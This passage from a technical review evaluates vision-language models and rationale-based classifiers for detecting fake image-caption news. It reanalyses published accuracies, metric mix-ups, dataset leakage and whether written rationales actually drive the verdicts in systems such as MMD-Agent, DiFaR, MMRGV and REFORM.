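- Self-consistency, in which it answers several times and the majority wins.
- Multi-step reasoning, in which it analyses each kind of evidence in a separate call and then draws the analyses together.

The table gives accuracy on 240 posts, with the accuracy on real and on fake posts in brackets.

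| Strategy | Qwen-VL-7B | Gemini-2.0-Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 54.8% (84.2 / 24.1) | 83.8% (98.3 / 69.2) | 88.3% (98.3 / 78.3) |
| Prompt ensembles | 67.1% (90.0 / 44.0) | 85.4% (98.3 / 72.5) | 90.0% (100 / 80.0) |
| Self-consistency | 61.0% (64.0 / 58.2) | 86.7% (98.3 / 75.0) | 88.3% (97.5 / 79.2) |
| Multi-step | 62.1% (78.4 / 45.9) | 81.3% (90.0 / 72.5) | 91.3% (91.7 / 90.8) |

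Xiao and colleagues conclude that stronger models depend less on the prompting strategy. Their results are consistent with this: the gap between the best and worst strategies is 3.0 points for GPT-4o, 5.4 for Gemini and 12.3 for Qwen. But these are only three models, and GPT-4o, at 88%, had less room to improve. Its 3-point gap also amounts to only seven posts, a difference that chance could easily produce.

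None of the four strategies asks for a label without reasoning, so the table can't show whether reasoning helped. *MMM-Fact* (2025), a fact-checking dataset with images, has the same limitation. It reports that CoT gave the strongest results for LLaVA and GPT-4 and cites this as confirmation that explicit steps help, but it compares CoT only with two other reasoning prompts.

XFacta allows a comparison of CoT prompting with and without evidence. Evidence raised GPT-4o's score from 70.8% to 88.3% and Gemini's from 71.7% to 83.8%. For these two models, it mattered far more than the choice of reasoning strategy. Qwen's score fell from 60.8% to 54.8% with evidence, so the claim by Xiao and colleagues that evidence consistently helps is too strong. With CoT and evidence, Qwen classified three quarters of the fake posts as real.

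Multi-step reasoning changed the kind of errors GPT-4o made more than its accuracy. The model caught 15 more of the 120 fake posts than it did with CoT, but wrongly flagged 8 more of the 120 real ones. Some of those real posts came from reputable outlets that had illustrated a story with a picture of a different event. Xiao and colleagues did not count this as misinformation, because the outlets did not intend to mislead, but they consider the model's "overly strict" behaviour useful.

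Multi-step reasoning looks less useful where fakes are rare. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 posts are fake. At the rates above, GPT-4o with CoT would catch 39 fakes and wrongly flag 16 real posts, while multi-step reasoning would catch six more fakes but wrongly flag 63 more real posts. A newsroom that wants to hear about every misused picture might accept that, but a platform that hides flagged posts probably shouldn't.

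### MMD-Agent: three checks and a look in Wikipedia

Liu and colleagues' MMD-Agent combines reasoning and retrieval to check the text, the image and whether the two match. To check the text, the VLM picks out the main people, places and things and looks them up in Wikipedia. To check the image, it looks for conflicts with the facts or common sense. The three checks take 49 seconds per item on LLaVA-1.6-34B, instead of 6.

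With the benchmark's four labels (real, false text, false image, mismatch), MMD-Agent raised LLaVA-1.6-34B's macro-F1 on the 1,000 validation items from 25.7 to 49.9. Liu and colleagues also added its parts one at a time, so the gain can be divided among them.

| Procedure | Overall | Real | False text | False image | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 25.7 | 58.5 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 38.6 |
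| Three separate checks | 36.0 | 45.8 | 16.5 | 32.5 | 49.0 |
| … plus reasoning and Wikipedia for the text | 41.0 | 46.4 | 37.6 | 32.8 | 47.2 |
| … plus reasoning about the image | 48.7 | 46.8 | 37.6 | 61.7 | 48.6 |
| … plus reasoning about the match (full MMD-Agent) | 49.9 | 51.1 | 37.6 | 61.7 | 49.2 |
| Full MMD-Agent without Wikipedia | 43.8 | 49.7 | 18.0 | 61.0 | 46.3 |

Splitting the task into three questions accounts for 10.3 of the 24.2 points. Written reasoning without Wikipedia adds 7.8, and Wikipedia adds another 6.1. The largest part of the gain therefore required no written reasoning. Similarly, Tan later beat MMD-Agent with a direct prompt that defined the labels better.

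Reasoning helped mainly with false images, and retrieval with false text. For false text, reasoning without Wikipedia raised F1 only from 16.5 to 18.0, because reasoning helps little when the model doesn't know whether a claim is true. Adding Wikipedia raised F1 to 37.6. For false images, reasoning about the picture raised F1 from 32.8 to 61.7, and Wikipedia made almost no difference.

That is the clearest benefit of written reasoning in any of these comparisons, and it concerns pictures, where reasoning had seemed least likely to help. The kind of picture probably explains this. Liu and colleagues excluded purely cosmetic edits and chose images that conflict with the facts, such as one showing the Queen's face in the Thames. A model can detect that conflict from the content of the scene, without the low-level traces that image encoders tend to lose. The figure is also based on only about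 100 false images and one model.

### A higher macro-F1 from guessing

The results differ when the task is only to classify an item as real or fake. With InstructBLIP-13B on the validation set, MMD-Agent raised macro-F1 from 41.1 to 51.3 but lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 53.1%. With the simple prompt, InstructBLIP labeled almost every item fake, which is correct 70% of the time on this benchmark. MMD-Agent raised macro-F1 because the model now used both labels, but accuracy fell because many of those labels were wrong.

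This holds on the 10,000 test items for all six models that Liu and colleagues ran with and without the instruction to reason. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and macro-recall. If $f$ is the share of fake items that the model labels fake and $r$ is the share of real items that it labels real, accuracy is $0.7f + 0.3r$ and macro-recall is $(f+r)/2$.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Fakes caught | Real items recognised |
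|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILA-13B | 41.1 → 56.6 | 70.0% → 71.2% | 100% → 92% | 0% → 22% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 41.1 → 47.9 | 69.8% → 49.9% | 100% → 50% | 0% → 51% |
| BLIP-2 | 30.6 → 51.8 | 34.9% → 53.5% | 7% → 52% | 100% → 58% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 42.3 → 50.2 | 69.5% → 71.3% | 99% → 97% | 2% → 10% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 64.3 → 68.1 | 64.8% → 75.6% | 54% → 89% | 89% → 45% |
| GPT-4V | 74.2 → 72.8 | 76.4% → 75.0% | 76% → 74% | 78% → 76% |

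Random guessing between two labels would give an accuracy of 50% and a macro-F1 of 47.9 on this test set. InstructBLIP with MMD-Agent scores 49.9% and 47.9, so it improved no more than it would have by guessing. With four labels, random guessing gives a macro-F1 of 24.0, and MMD-Agent likewise raised VILA from 11.6 to 24.0 and InstructBLIP from 13.9 to 24.5. A detector that always gives the same label can therefore raise its macro-F1 by switching to random answers.

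LLaVA-1.6-34B became more accurate by calling many more items fake. It caught 89% of the fakes, up from 54%, but recognised only 45% of the real items, down from 89%. Overall accuracy rose because 70% of the items in the test set are fake. If only half were fake, accuracy would have fallen from about 72% to 67%. Three checks give a model three chances to find something wrong, and the pattern resembles over-verification, in which extra checks lead a model to call more true items fake.

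GPT-4V, the strongest of the six models, did not improve on this question and did slightly worse on the test set. With four labels, its score rose from 48.8 to 61.5, so the separate checks helped it identify what was wrong with an item but did not help it detect whether there was a problem.

MMD-Agent also did poorly on XFacta's real posts. Xiao and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and got 68.2% accuracy after excluding 284 of the 2,160 test posts because its answers were ambiguous. Counting those as errors would lower the accuracy to 59%. On the smaller set of 240 posts, GPT-4o with CoT and no evidence had reached 70.8%. Wikipedia is a poor source for events of the past few weeks, which may explain much of MMD-Agent's poor result.

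### Models that can switch their reasoning off

All of these comparisons use models from 2025 or earlier. Many newer models reason by default because their training rewards it, so adding "Let's think step by step" makes little difference. Some have a setting that turns this "thinking" on or off. Comparing the two modes is a better test than adding a sentence to the prompt, because the setting controls whether the model reasons at all. A search found no such comparison on image-text news with 2026 models, so the closest evidence comes from other tasks.

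*PURE* (2026), a benchmark on whether two product listings describe the same product, isolates the effect of thinking. It compares models including Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with thinking on and off, using the same 1,457 questions, evidence, prompts and answer format. With thinking on, DeepSeek sometimes took a missing detail, or a difference unrelated to the product's identity, as evidence of a conflict. A fake-news detector that treated captions and photographs this way would call true items fake.

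In *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), which tests spatial understanding of video, the effect of thinking varied by model. Thinking lowered the score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 by 1.3 points but raised that of the 9-billion-parameter version by 6.7. It raised Grok-4.1-Fast's score by 3.2 points and lowered GLM-4.6V-Flash's by 0.9. Thinking helped eight of nine models combine information from several frames (by 3.9 points on average), but made six of the nine worse at reporting what was in the current view. If the same holds for news items, thinking should help more with comparing a picture and its caption than with spotting an edit, though MFC-Bench's results show no sign of this.

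Results on recalling facts are also mixed. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) tested whether VLMs can recall facts about things shown in a picture. They often do this less well than when the question names the thing. With a CoT prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash closed this gap, while LLaVA-1.5-7B lost about a point because its answers became less structured.

A text-only experiment suggests that misleading information can reduce or even reverse the benefit of thinking, which is a particular risk for news. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) gave language models extra information of varying quality with each question. Without extra information, thinking raised accuracy by 9.9 points for Qwen and 13.0 for Hunyuan. With misleading information, Qwen's gain shrank to 2 or 3 points, and Hunyuan did worse with thinking than without when given two misleading pieces at once. A fake news item is itself misleading,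 and a web search for it may well return more misleading information.

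## Passing the model's analysis to a separate trained classifier

In the prompt comparisons, the same model produced the reasoning and the verdict. In another design, a VLM analyses a news item from several angles, and a much smaller network, trained on labelled news, classifies the item from its content and these analyses.

In *From Predictions to Analyses*, Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2025) noticed that VLMs wrote reasonable analyses from one angle at a time, but did clearly worse than small trained detectors when they had to combine these into a verdict. They therefore built their system, EARAM, to pass the VLM's analyses to a separate trained classifier. Hu and colleagues had found much the same with text-only news. *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* (2025) describes their solution, in which the language model only advises a specialised classifier.

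### The same arguments, read by two judges

*Unveiling Fake News with Adversarial Arguments Generated by Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Luo and Wang, 2025) quantifies the problem using AAR, a related system by the same lead author. In AAR, a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT writes two texts about every item, one arguing that it is real and one that it is fake. The table shows how accuracy on four datasets varies with which model classifies the item and what input it uses.

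| Who decides, and from what | Pheme | Weibo | Twitter | MR2-en |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, from its two arguments | 57.4% | 64.1% | 55.9% | 53.3% |
| Classifier, from the arguments only | 74.3% | 75.2% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| Classifier, from the news only | 83.1% | 86.0% | 81.7% | 85.5% |
| Classifier, from the news and an ordinary evaluation by LLaVA | 85.2% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| Classifier, from the news and both arguments | 92.8% | 93.1% | 92.4% | 91.3% |

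Using the arguments, the classifier scored 11 to 17 points higher than LLaVA did. The arguments repeat much of the news item, so some of the difference may come from the classifier having learned which topics tend to be fake in each dataset, rather than from better judgement.

Adding both arguments to the news raised accuracy by 5.8 to 10.7 points, while adding an ordinary evaluation by LLaVA raised it by only 1.5 points on average. These large gains are measured against a weak detector. The best competing detectors, which used no VLM arguments, came within 0.1 to 2.2 points of the full system. The version without arguments also lacks the network layers that process them, so the text of the arguments may not account for the whole gain.

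### DiFaR: five prompts and two filters

*DiFaR* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison because it adds rationales to existing detectors without changing their design. GPT-4o first analyses the item in response to five separate prompts. Two concern the text (its sentiment and any propaganda tactics), two concern the picture (the objects in it and a general description), and one asks whether the text and picture are consistent. After each analysis, GPT-4o must say whether the item is real or fake and explain why. Each rationale consists of the analysis plus this judgement, so the detector can receive up to five verdicts.

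DiFaR then splits the rationales into sentences and filters them. To score a sentence $r$ for factuality, it retrieves Wikipedia documents $d_1, \dots, d_p$ and takes the best match:

$$s_f(r) = \max_{1 \le i \le p} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{stance}(r, d_i) + \text{summary}(r, d_i)\big)$$

The stance score, from 0 to 1, measures how strongly the document supports the sentence, and the summary score measures how well the sentence summarises the document. The relevance filter uses the cosine similarity between the encoded sentence and the encoded news text. Each filter keeps the top half.

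Because the cut-off is relative, half the sentences pass the factuality filter and half fail, regardless of how many are true. The score also depends on what Wikipedia covers, which will rarely include details like the shadows in a particular photograph, even if GPT-4o describes them accurately.

Finally, a text encoder turns each sentence $\tilde t_i$ of the news text and of the surviving rationales into a vector, and DiFaR averages the $n$ vectors:

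$$\tilde{\mathbf t} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{encoder}(\tilde t_i)$$

Averaging lets the method work with detectors that accept only 77 tokens of text. It also gives the rationales a great deal of weight. If a one-sentence caption comes with 39 sentences of rationale, the caption makes up 2.5% of the average. Averaging also discards the order of the sentences, so although GPT-4o may have reasoned step by step, the detector cannot follow the argument from one sentence to the next.

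Wan and colleagues tested three detectors on about 1,000 items from each of four datasets. They used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the items, tests on the rest, and repeats until every item has been tested. The figures below are accuracies without and with DiFaR's rationales.

| Detector | Fakeddit | FakeNewsNet | FineFake | MMFakeBench | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
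| CLIP | 86.0 → 85.3 | 86.6 → 84.6 | 75.7 → 77.1 | 84.3 → 85.2 | −0.1 |
| CAFE | 87.4 → 90.5 | 86.8 → 88.8 | 76.2 → 80.2 | 85.4 → 88.6 | +3.1 |
| COOLANT | 86.4 → 90.8 | 85.7 → 89.3 | 76.2 → 81.2 | 83.2 → 90.4 | +5.1 |

The paper reports gains of up to 8.7%. That figure is relative to the starting score of COOLANT, which gained 7.2 points on MMFakeBench. The rationales did not improve the simplest detector, a small classifier on top of CLIP's features. Wan and colleagues suggest that more complex detectors are better at extracting useful information from the rationales.

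With 1,000 items, the 95% interval around a difference between two accuracies near 88% is about ±2.8 points if the scores are independent. COOLANT's gains on all four datasets are larger than chance would easily produce. Each detector was trained five times per fold, and only the best run was reported. If that run was picked using the test items, the scores are inflated, probably both with and without rationales.

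The ablations show which rationales helped COOLANT:

| Rationales given to COOLANT | Mean accuracy over the four datasets |
|---|---|
| None | 82.9% |
| From a generic request for a verdict and explanation | 82.9% |
| From one CoT prompt | 86.0% |
| From five CoT prompts, unfiltered | 86.6% |
| From five CoT prompts, filtered | 87.9% |

A generic explanation gave no gain on average. Asking GPT-4o to analyse one specific aspect first gave more than half of the full gain, and the filters added 1.3 points. The case for using all five prompts is weaker. COOLANT averaged 87.5% with only the two prompts about the picture, and it did slightly better on MMFakeBench with only the consistency prompt than with all five (91.0% against 90.4%), though differences this small could be due to chance.

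Wan and colleagues also re-ran EARAM, which scored 82.6% on Fakeddit, 82.9% on FakeNewsNet and 73.8% on FineFake. The plain CLIP classifier, which used no rationales, beat it on all three. When they gave EARAM's rationales to their own three detectors, accuracy fell in nine of twelve cases. Training sets of 800 items or fewer may have put EARAM at a disadvantage, but its rationales don't help every classifier.

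### MMRGV: deciding how far to trust each rationale

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Multimodal Fake News Detection by Multi-perspective Rationale Generation and Verification*, filter whole rationales instead of sentences. Their system, MMRGV, gives Qwen2-VL-72B a prompt with four solved examples and has it examine the text, the picture and the match between them. For each of these, the model writes a rationale and judges the item real, fake or undetermined.

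During training, MMRGV learns to predict whether each of these judgements was right. It also learns a gate $g_v$ between 0 and 1 for each angle $v$, which scales that angle's contribution. According to the abstract, the system reconciles contradictions among the rationales, but in the published equations each gate depends only on the rationale and news content for its own angle. A later step combines the three angles with learned weights, and no step explicitly checks whether two rationales contradict each other.

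The equations also limit what a rationale can contribute. If $R_v$ is the encoded rationale and $X_v$ the encoded news content for the same angle, MMRGV computes

$$R'_v = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(R_v W_q)(X_v W_k)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) X_v W_v$$

where the $W$ matrices are learned and $d$ is the number of features. It then averages $R'_v$ and multiplies the result by the gate. The rationale appears only inside the softmax, which sets weights, and what those weights combine is the news content. So the rationale influences which parts of the item count and by how much, but its own content does not go directly to the final classifier.

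MMRGV reached an accuracy of 0.9972 on Twitter, 0.9663 on Weibo and 0.8772 on GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news. Chen and colleagues do not report results without any rationales, so it is unclear how much the rationales contribute to these scores. On Weibo, removing one angle at a time lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.3 points. RoBERTa, a small language model that reads only the text, scored 0.9179 on Weibo, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the rationales because MMRGV also uses the picture, a VLM-written caption and a different architecture.

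ARG, Hu and colleagues' system, comes closer to a direct comparison because it adds rationales to a RoBERTa classifier. Chen and colleagues rebuilt it with rationales from Qwen2-VL. Their version scored 1.9 points higher than plain RoBERTa on Twitter and 1.0 higher on GossipCop, but 4.8 lower on Weibo. Because they rebuilt it as a competitor, they may not have tuned it as carefully as the original.

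### What 99.72% says about the Twitter dataset

The test set is a fifth of the Twitter posts, or about 2,839 items, so MMRGV's accuracy of 0.9972 means 8 errors. CSFND, a detector that uses no rationales, made 6. When Chen and colleagues removed the training objective that aligns pictures with rationales, MMRGV made 2. These results differ by only a handful of posts, so the test can't measure what rationales contribute.

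The dataset is also much smaller than its post count suggests. *Enhancing Multimodal Misinformation Detection by Replaying the Whole Story* (2025) counts 13,924 posts but only 514 images, or about 27 posts per image. Chen and colleagues put 60% of the posts in the training set and kept the same proportions of real and fake posts in each set, but they do not mention keeping posts about the same event together. If they otherwise split at random, the chance that a test post's image never appeared in training is $0.4^{k-1}$ for an image used in $k$ posts, or about 1 in 3,800 for an image used in ten. A detector could then score very well by remembering which images appeared in fake posts.

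The scores fit this suspicion. RoBERTa and ARG, which process text but do not encode the picture, scored 89.0% and 90.9%. The three trained systems that do encode it scored between 98.7% and 99.8%. The pictures may also contain genuine evidence, but Qwen2-VL, which received them without being trained on these posts, scored only 74.0%.

The benchmark's creators had guarded against this by using different events in the original development and test sets, according to *Improving Generalization for Multimodal Fake News Detection* (2023). Even so, *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?* (2022) found that the two classes had different vocabulary, with "syrian" and "HERO" prominent in the fake posts and "earthquake" and "hurricane" in the real ones.

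Weibo has a different weakness. Its real items come from the news agency Xinhua and its fakes from a platform that exposes rumours, so a detector may partly be learning to recognise the agency's style. *Exploiting Multi-domain Visual Information for Fake News Detection* (2019) at least kept posts about the same event together when splitting the data, by first sorting them into 200 clusters. The posts also date from 2012–2016, well before today's image generators, according to *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which offers a replacement dataset with posts from 2024 to 2026 and labels for AI-generated content.

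GossipCop is the most informative of the three datasets, partly because MMRGV's results on it are unimpressive. Only 22% of the items in GossipCop are fake, so always answering "real" would give 78.0% accuracy. MMRGV reaches 87.7%, which is 1.1 points above RoBERTa, and still misses 38% of the fake items.

### LLM-MRD: reasoning that disappears after training

Running a large VLM several times per post is expensive. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-MRD*, therefore use the VLM only in training. Qwen2.5-VL, the teacher, writes one explanation about the text, one about the picture and one about their consistency. A sentence encoder turns each into a vector $f'_v$. A student with 358 million parameters computes its own features $f_v$ from the news item and learns to predict a correction:

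$$\hat f_v = f_v + d_v$$

Training pushes the corrected features $\hat f_v$ towards both the teacher's vector and the right verdict. Once trained, the student needs no VLM and takes 17 milliseconds per item, compared with 158 for a competing model with 7 billion parameters.

| Version | Weibo | Weibo-21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LLM-MRD | 95.3% | 95.9% | 90.2% |
| Teacher without the specialised prompts | 91.8% | 91.3% | 85.8% |
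| No teacher | 90.2% | 92.1% | 85.4% |

The teacher appears to add 3.8 to 5.1 points, and nearly all of that gain depends on the specialised prompts. DiFaR's generic explanations were also useless. As with AAR, the student without its teacher is weaker than existing detectors, and the full system beats the best competitor on each dataset by only 0.3 to 1.8 points.

The gain is probably smaller than reported. When a detector gives every item one of two labels, its accuracy is a weighted average of the F1 scores for the two classes, so it must lie between them. For the detector without the teacher, Zhou and colleagues report F1 scores of 91.6 and 91.4 on Weibo but an accuracy of 90.2%, which is impossible. If the F1 scores are right, the teacher added about 3.8 points on Weibo instead of 5.1, and between 2.3 and 2.8 on Weibo-21 instead of 3.8.

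### Evidence for the verdict, not a record of it

In all these systems, the classifier produces the verdict. The VLM's text may influence that verdict, but it doesn't record how the classifier reached it. Even a perfect account of how the VLM assessed the item would not by itself explain the classifier's verdict.

The gap is clear in AAR, where LLaVA writes a case for "real" and a case for "fake" for every item, so there is a readable argument to print beside whichever verdict the classifier gives. In EARAM, the VLM writes an explanation after the small model has judged. *HybridNet* (2026), which also uses a light classifier to weigh a VLM's observations, claims to provide "interpretable explanations alongside final outputs". LLM-MRD produces no text for a new item, and a teacher's explanation shown beside the student's verdict would come from a different model.

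A classifier can also misclassify an item despite a good rationale. In one of DiFaR's examples, COOLANT misclassified a fake item both without a rationale and with a single one that correctly identified the problem. It classified the item correctly only when given the full filtered set. Filtering improved COOLANT's accuracy but made the rationales less helpful to human experts, perhaps because deleting sentences left them disjointed. Three misinformation experts compared pairs of rationales for helpfulness, and DiFaR's unfiltered rationales did well, though the experts agreed with one another only modestly.

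Chen and colleagues report that MMRGV corrects more than 90% of the VLM's wrong judgements on Weibo, and they attribute this to its checking of the rationales. But a classifier that ignored the rationales would correct about 96.6% of those judgements if it had the same 96.6% accuracy and its errors were unrelated to the VLM's. The correction rate is therefore not evidence that the gates work. It does mean that the final verdict contradicts at least one rationale's conclusion for most items the VLM misjudged.

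Ablations don't settle how much a classifier uses the text either. They train a new classifier, which can learn to get from the news item what the old one took from the rationales. A better test keeps the trained classifier and the news item $x_i$ fixed and replaces only the rationale $R_i$ with one from another item, $R_{\pi(i)}$. The share of verdicts that change is

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i, R_i) \ne f(x_i, R_{\pi(i)})\big]$$

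where $f$ is the classifier's verdict and the bracket counts 1 when the two verdicts differ. The replacement should come from an item on a similar topic about which the VLM reached the opposite conclusion. If $U$ is close to zero, the rationale had little to do with the verdicts. A high $U$ is harder to read, because the classifier never saw mismatched pairs in training and may react to the mismatch itself. Rewriting one finding in the original rationale would avoid most of that problem.

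Another useful test of DiFaR would be to delete every sentence in which GPT-4o states its verdict, or to give COOLANT only the five verdicts. If COOLANT performed as well with the verdicts alone as with the full text, it would be tallying verdicts, and the analysis printed beside its answer would explain very little.

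## Training detectors to write out their reasoning

Several recent detectors use one model trained to write both a rationale and a verdict, rather than a VLM that only advises a separate classifier. Their developers report higher accuracy, especially on kinds of forgery absent from the training data.

Such a gain could arise because the model uses the rationale it has just written, or because learning to write rationales changed how it encodes pictures and captions. The second effect might help even if the model wrote nothing at test time. Distinguishing these explanations requires a version of the model trained on labels alone, and verdicts that the rationale-trained model gives without a rationale. *Cultivating Forensic Reasoning for Generalizable Multimodal Manipulation Detection*, the paper on REFORM, includes both.

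### Imitating a teacher that already knows the answer

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. A larger model, the teacher, writes a rationale for each training item, and a smaller one, the student, learns to reproduce it. For an item $x$ and a teacher's rationale of tokens $r_1, \dots, r_L$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log P(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

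The loss is low when the student gives each of the teacher's tokens a high probability. It measures how closely the student matches the teacher's text, so the student learns the teacher's false sentences as readily as its true ones.

Developers often show the teacher model the correct label. For example, REFORM gives its teacher, InternVL3.5-30B, a statement such as "the image has been manipulated using face swap". The prompt then asks the teacher to reason "without assuming any prior knowledge" of whether the item is authentic, and to finish by justifying the label it was given.

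Showing the teacher model the label prevents it from producing a rationale for the wrong verdict, but it also makes the rationale a justification of a given answer. A teacher that detects no trace of the face swap still has to write something about the face. The student model then learns to write equally confident text without having the label.

### Rewarding the better responses in a group

The next step is usually Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same item, often eight, and a program scores each of them. A response with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

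$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose six of eight responses give the right verdict and receive a reward of 1, while the other two receive 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that item.

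Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of response $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximises the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

The clipping removes the incentive to change a response's probability by much more than a fraction $\epsilon$ in one update. Most versions also penalise large departures from the starting model.

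GRPO uses labels and scoring rules, without a teacher. But each response gets a single advantage, which applies to all of its tokens. If a response reaches the right verdict with one true observation about a shadow and an invented one about a hairline, training makes both observations more likely.

Nearly all of these detectors get a reward for the right label and another for the right format. Some also get a reward when the reasoning agrees with the label, because a model can write reasoning that contradicts its own label.

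### REFORM's three stages

REFORM's developers built ROM, a dataset of 704,456 image-text pairs from five news sources. Some pairs are original, and the rest fall into nine categories. In eight of them, the picture has a swapped face, an altered facial attribute or a new background, or is entirely AI-generated, and the caption is either genuine or fabricated. The ninth pairs a genuine picture with a fabricated caption.

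REFORM is a small model with 376 million parameters. One encoder processes the picture and caption and passes its output to two decoders. The answer decoder gives the verdict, the type of manipulation and the location of any altered region, while the reason decoder writes the rationale.

In the first stage, the developers freeze most of the network. They train only the reason decoder and a set of extra input vectors, which have to pick up signs of manipulation for the rationale. In the second stage they unfreeze the main encoder and the answer decoder and train on rationales and answers together. They also add a consistency loss, which compares an internal summary of the rationale, $v^R$, with one of the answer, $v^A$:

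$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \max\{0,\ \eta - \cos(v^R, v^A)\}$$

The best setting was $\eta = 0$, a very weak constraint under which the loss is zero unless the two vectors point in broadly opposite directions.

The third stage is GRPO with groups of eight. A response can earn up to three points for the correct verdict and manipulation types, one for the location, one for the format and two for consistency. To score consistency, a small text model called TinyBERT reads only the rationale and infers which manipulation of the picture and which of the caption it describes. If these inferences are $V^{\text{img}}$ and $V^{\text{txt}}$, and the answer decoder's predictions are $\hat c^{\text{img}}$ and $\hat c^{\text{txt}}$, the reward is

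$$R_c = \mathbf{1}[V^{\text{img}} = \hat c^{\text{img}}] + \mathbf{1}[V^{\text{txt}} = \hat c^{\text{txt}}]$$

This formula does not include the true label. If REFORM wrongly classifies a genuine photograph as a face swap and generates a fluent description of the swapped face, it still receives the full consistency score.

TinyBERT learned to infer the manipulation from the teacher's rationales with more than 99% accuracy, without seeing the images. This result is less impressive because the prompt had asked the teacher to end by justifying the label. A rationale may earn the reward just by naming the manipulation, even if it contains no evidence.

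### Most of the gain comes from learning to write rationales

The ablation compares versions of REFORM trained on New York Times items and tested on all five sources.

| Training | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 84.88% |
| Answers and rationales | 87.76% |
| … plus the consistency loss | 87.84% |
| … plus GRPO | 88.22% |

Rationale writing accounts for 2.9 points of the 3.3-point gain. The consistency loss added less than a tenth of a point to accuracy here, although the developers call consistency between reasoning and judgment "crucial for optimal performance". GRPO, which includes the consistency reward, added 0.4 points.

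GRPO mattered more for naming the type of manipulation. For models trained on the Guardian, it raised mean average precision, a measure of how well a detector ranks items for each type, from 54.1 to 67.8. All the rewards together produced that gain, and the developers report a large jump when they added the reward for correct answers.

REFORM's answers-only version scores slightly below AMD, an earlier detector that scored 85.9%. The full system beats AMD by 2.3 points, so its gain over the best competitor is smaller than its gain over the answers-only version, as with AAR and LLM-MRD.

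It is also unclear what in the rationales helped. The warm-up stage alone lasts four epochs, so the version with rationales may have done better only because it trained for longer. The quality of the teacher made little difference. When the developers replaced the 30-billion-parameter teacher with one of 3 billion, accuracy on the Guardian setting fell only from 81.5% to 80.7%. Even a weak teacher's rationales may contain enough useful detail, or any extra writing task about the picture might help. Training on rationales swapped between items with the same label could test this. If accuracy stayed at 87.8%, the rationales' details about particular pictures would not have mattered.

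General-purpose VLMs did far worse on ROM, with a mean accuracy of 43.3% for GPT-4o and 44.4% for Gemini-2.5. But they were prompted to output only the final answer, so this comparison doesn't show how well they would do with written reasoning.

### The verdict is the same with the rationale switched off

REFORM's two decoders run in parallel. Both receive the encoder's output, and neither receives what the other writes. For a verdict $y$ and a rationale $r$, this means

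$$P(y, r \mid x) = P(y \mid x)\,P(r \mid x), \quad\text{so}\quad P(y \mid x, r) = P(y \mid x)$$

REFORM's developers write that "the answer decoder does not depend on the generated rationale at inference time", so their "Fast Mode" switches off the reason decoder. This raises REFORM's speed from 1.03 to 13.17 items a second without changing any verdicts.

The rationale that REFORM writes for a new item therefore cannot affect its verdict on that item. Training on rationales did help REFORM, presumably by improving the encoder that both decoders share. Ai and colleagues propose that a rationale must raise the probability of the verdict. All of REFORM's rationales fail this standard because they don't change that probability.

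A rationale could still describe the process accurately without being part of it. Suppose the encoder has learned to detect a blurred jawline and both decoders rely on that. A rationale that mentions the jawline would then name what produced the verdict. It might count as faithful under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, but it would not under that of Barez and colleagues, who require the written steps to affect the answer.

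To check this, someone would have to sharpen the jawline in the picture and see whether the verdict changed. Agreement between the rationale and the verdict isn't evidence either way, because the developers trained REFORM to make them agree.

### An audit of the teacher

The paper does report a blinded audit of "rationale faithfulness", in which people checked how much of the known evidence of manipulation the rationales mentioned. Across 350 ROM items, the rationales mentioned 83.7% of the visual evidence and 82.2% of the textual evidence.

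However, the audit covered only the rationales written by the teacher, which had received the label, and not the text that REFORM itself writes. It also measured recall, which does not fall when a rationale adds invented evidence to the real evidence. The result suggests that the training data describes real traces most of the time, but it is not evidence of what produced any of REFORM's verdicts.

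### Two kinds of F1 in one table

The developers also tested REFORM on MMFakeBench without training it on that benchmark. They report an F1 of 74.9 on the validation items, compared with 51.8 for the best model with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and conclude that forensic reasoning lets a small model generalise better than much larger ones.

The two figures appear to be different kinds of F1. REFORM has a precision of 74.5%, a recall of 75.4% and an accuracy of 64.7%. If the precision and recall are for the class "fake", and 70% of the items are fake, the accuracy should be

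$$1 - 0.7\,(1 - 0.754) - 0.7 \times 0.754\left(\frac{1}{0.745} - 1\right) = 0.647$$

which matches exactly. The same calculation also reproduces REFORM's accuracy on the test items, 63.7%. The baselines' scores look macro-averaged instead. InstructBLIP-13B, for instance, called almost every item fake, and its F1 of 41.1 is about what that earns with macro-averaging.

The table below shows both macro-F1 and fake-class F1. REFORM's macro-F1 and the LLaVA baseline's fake-class F1 were calculated from the published scores.

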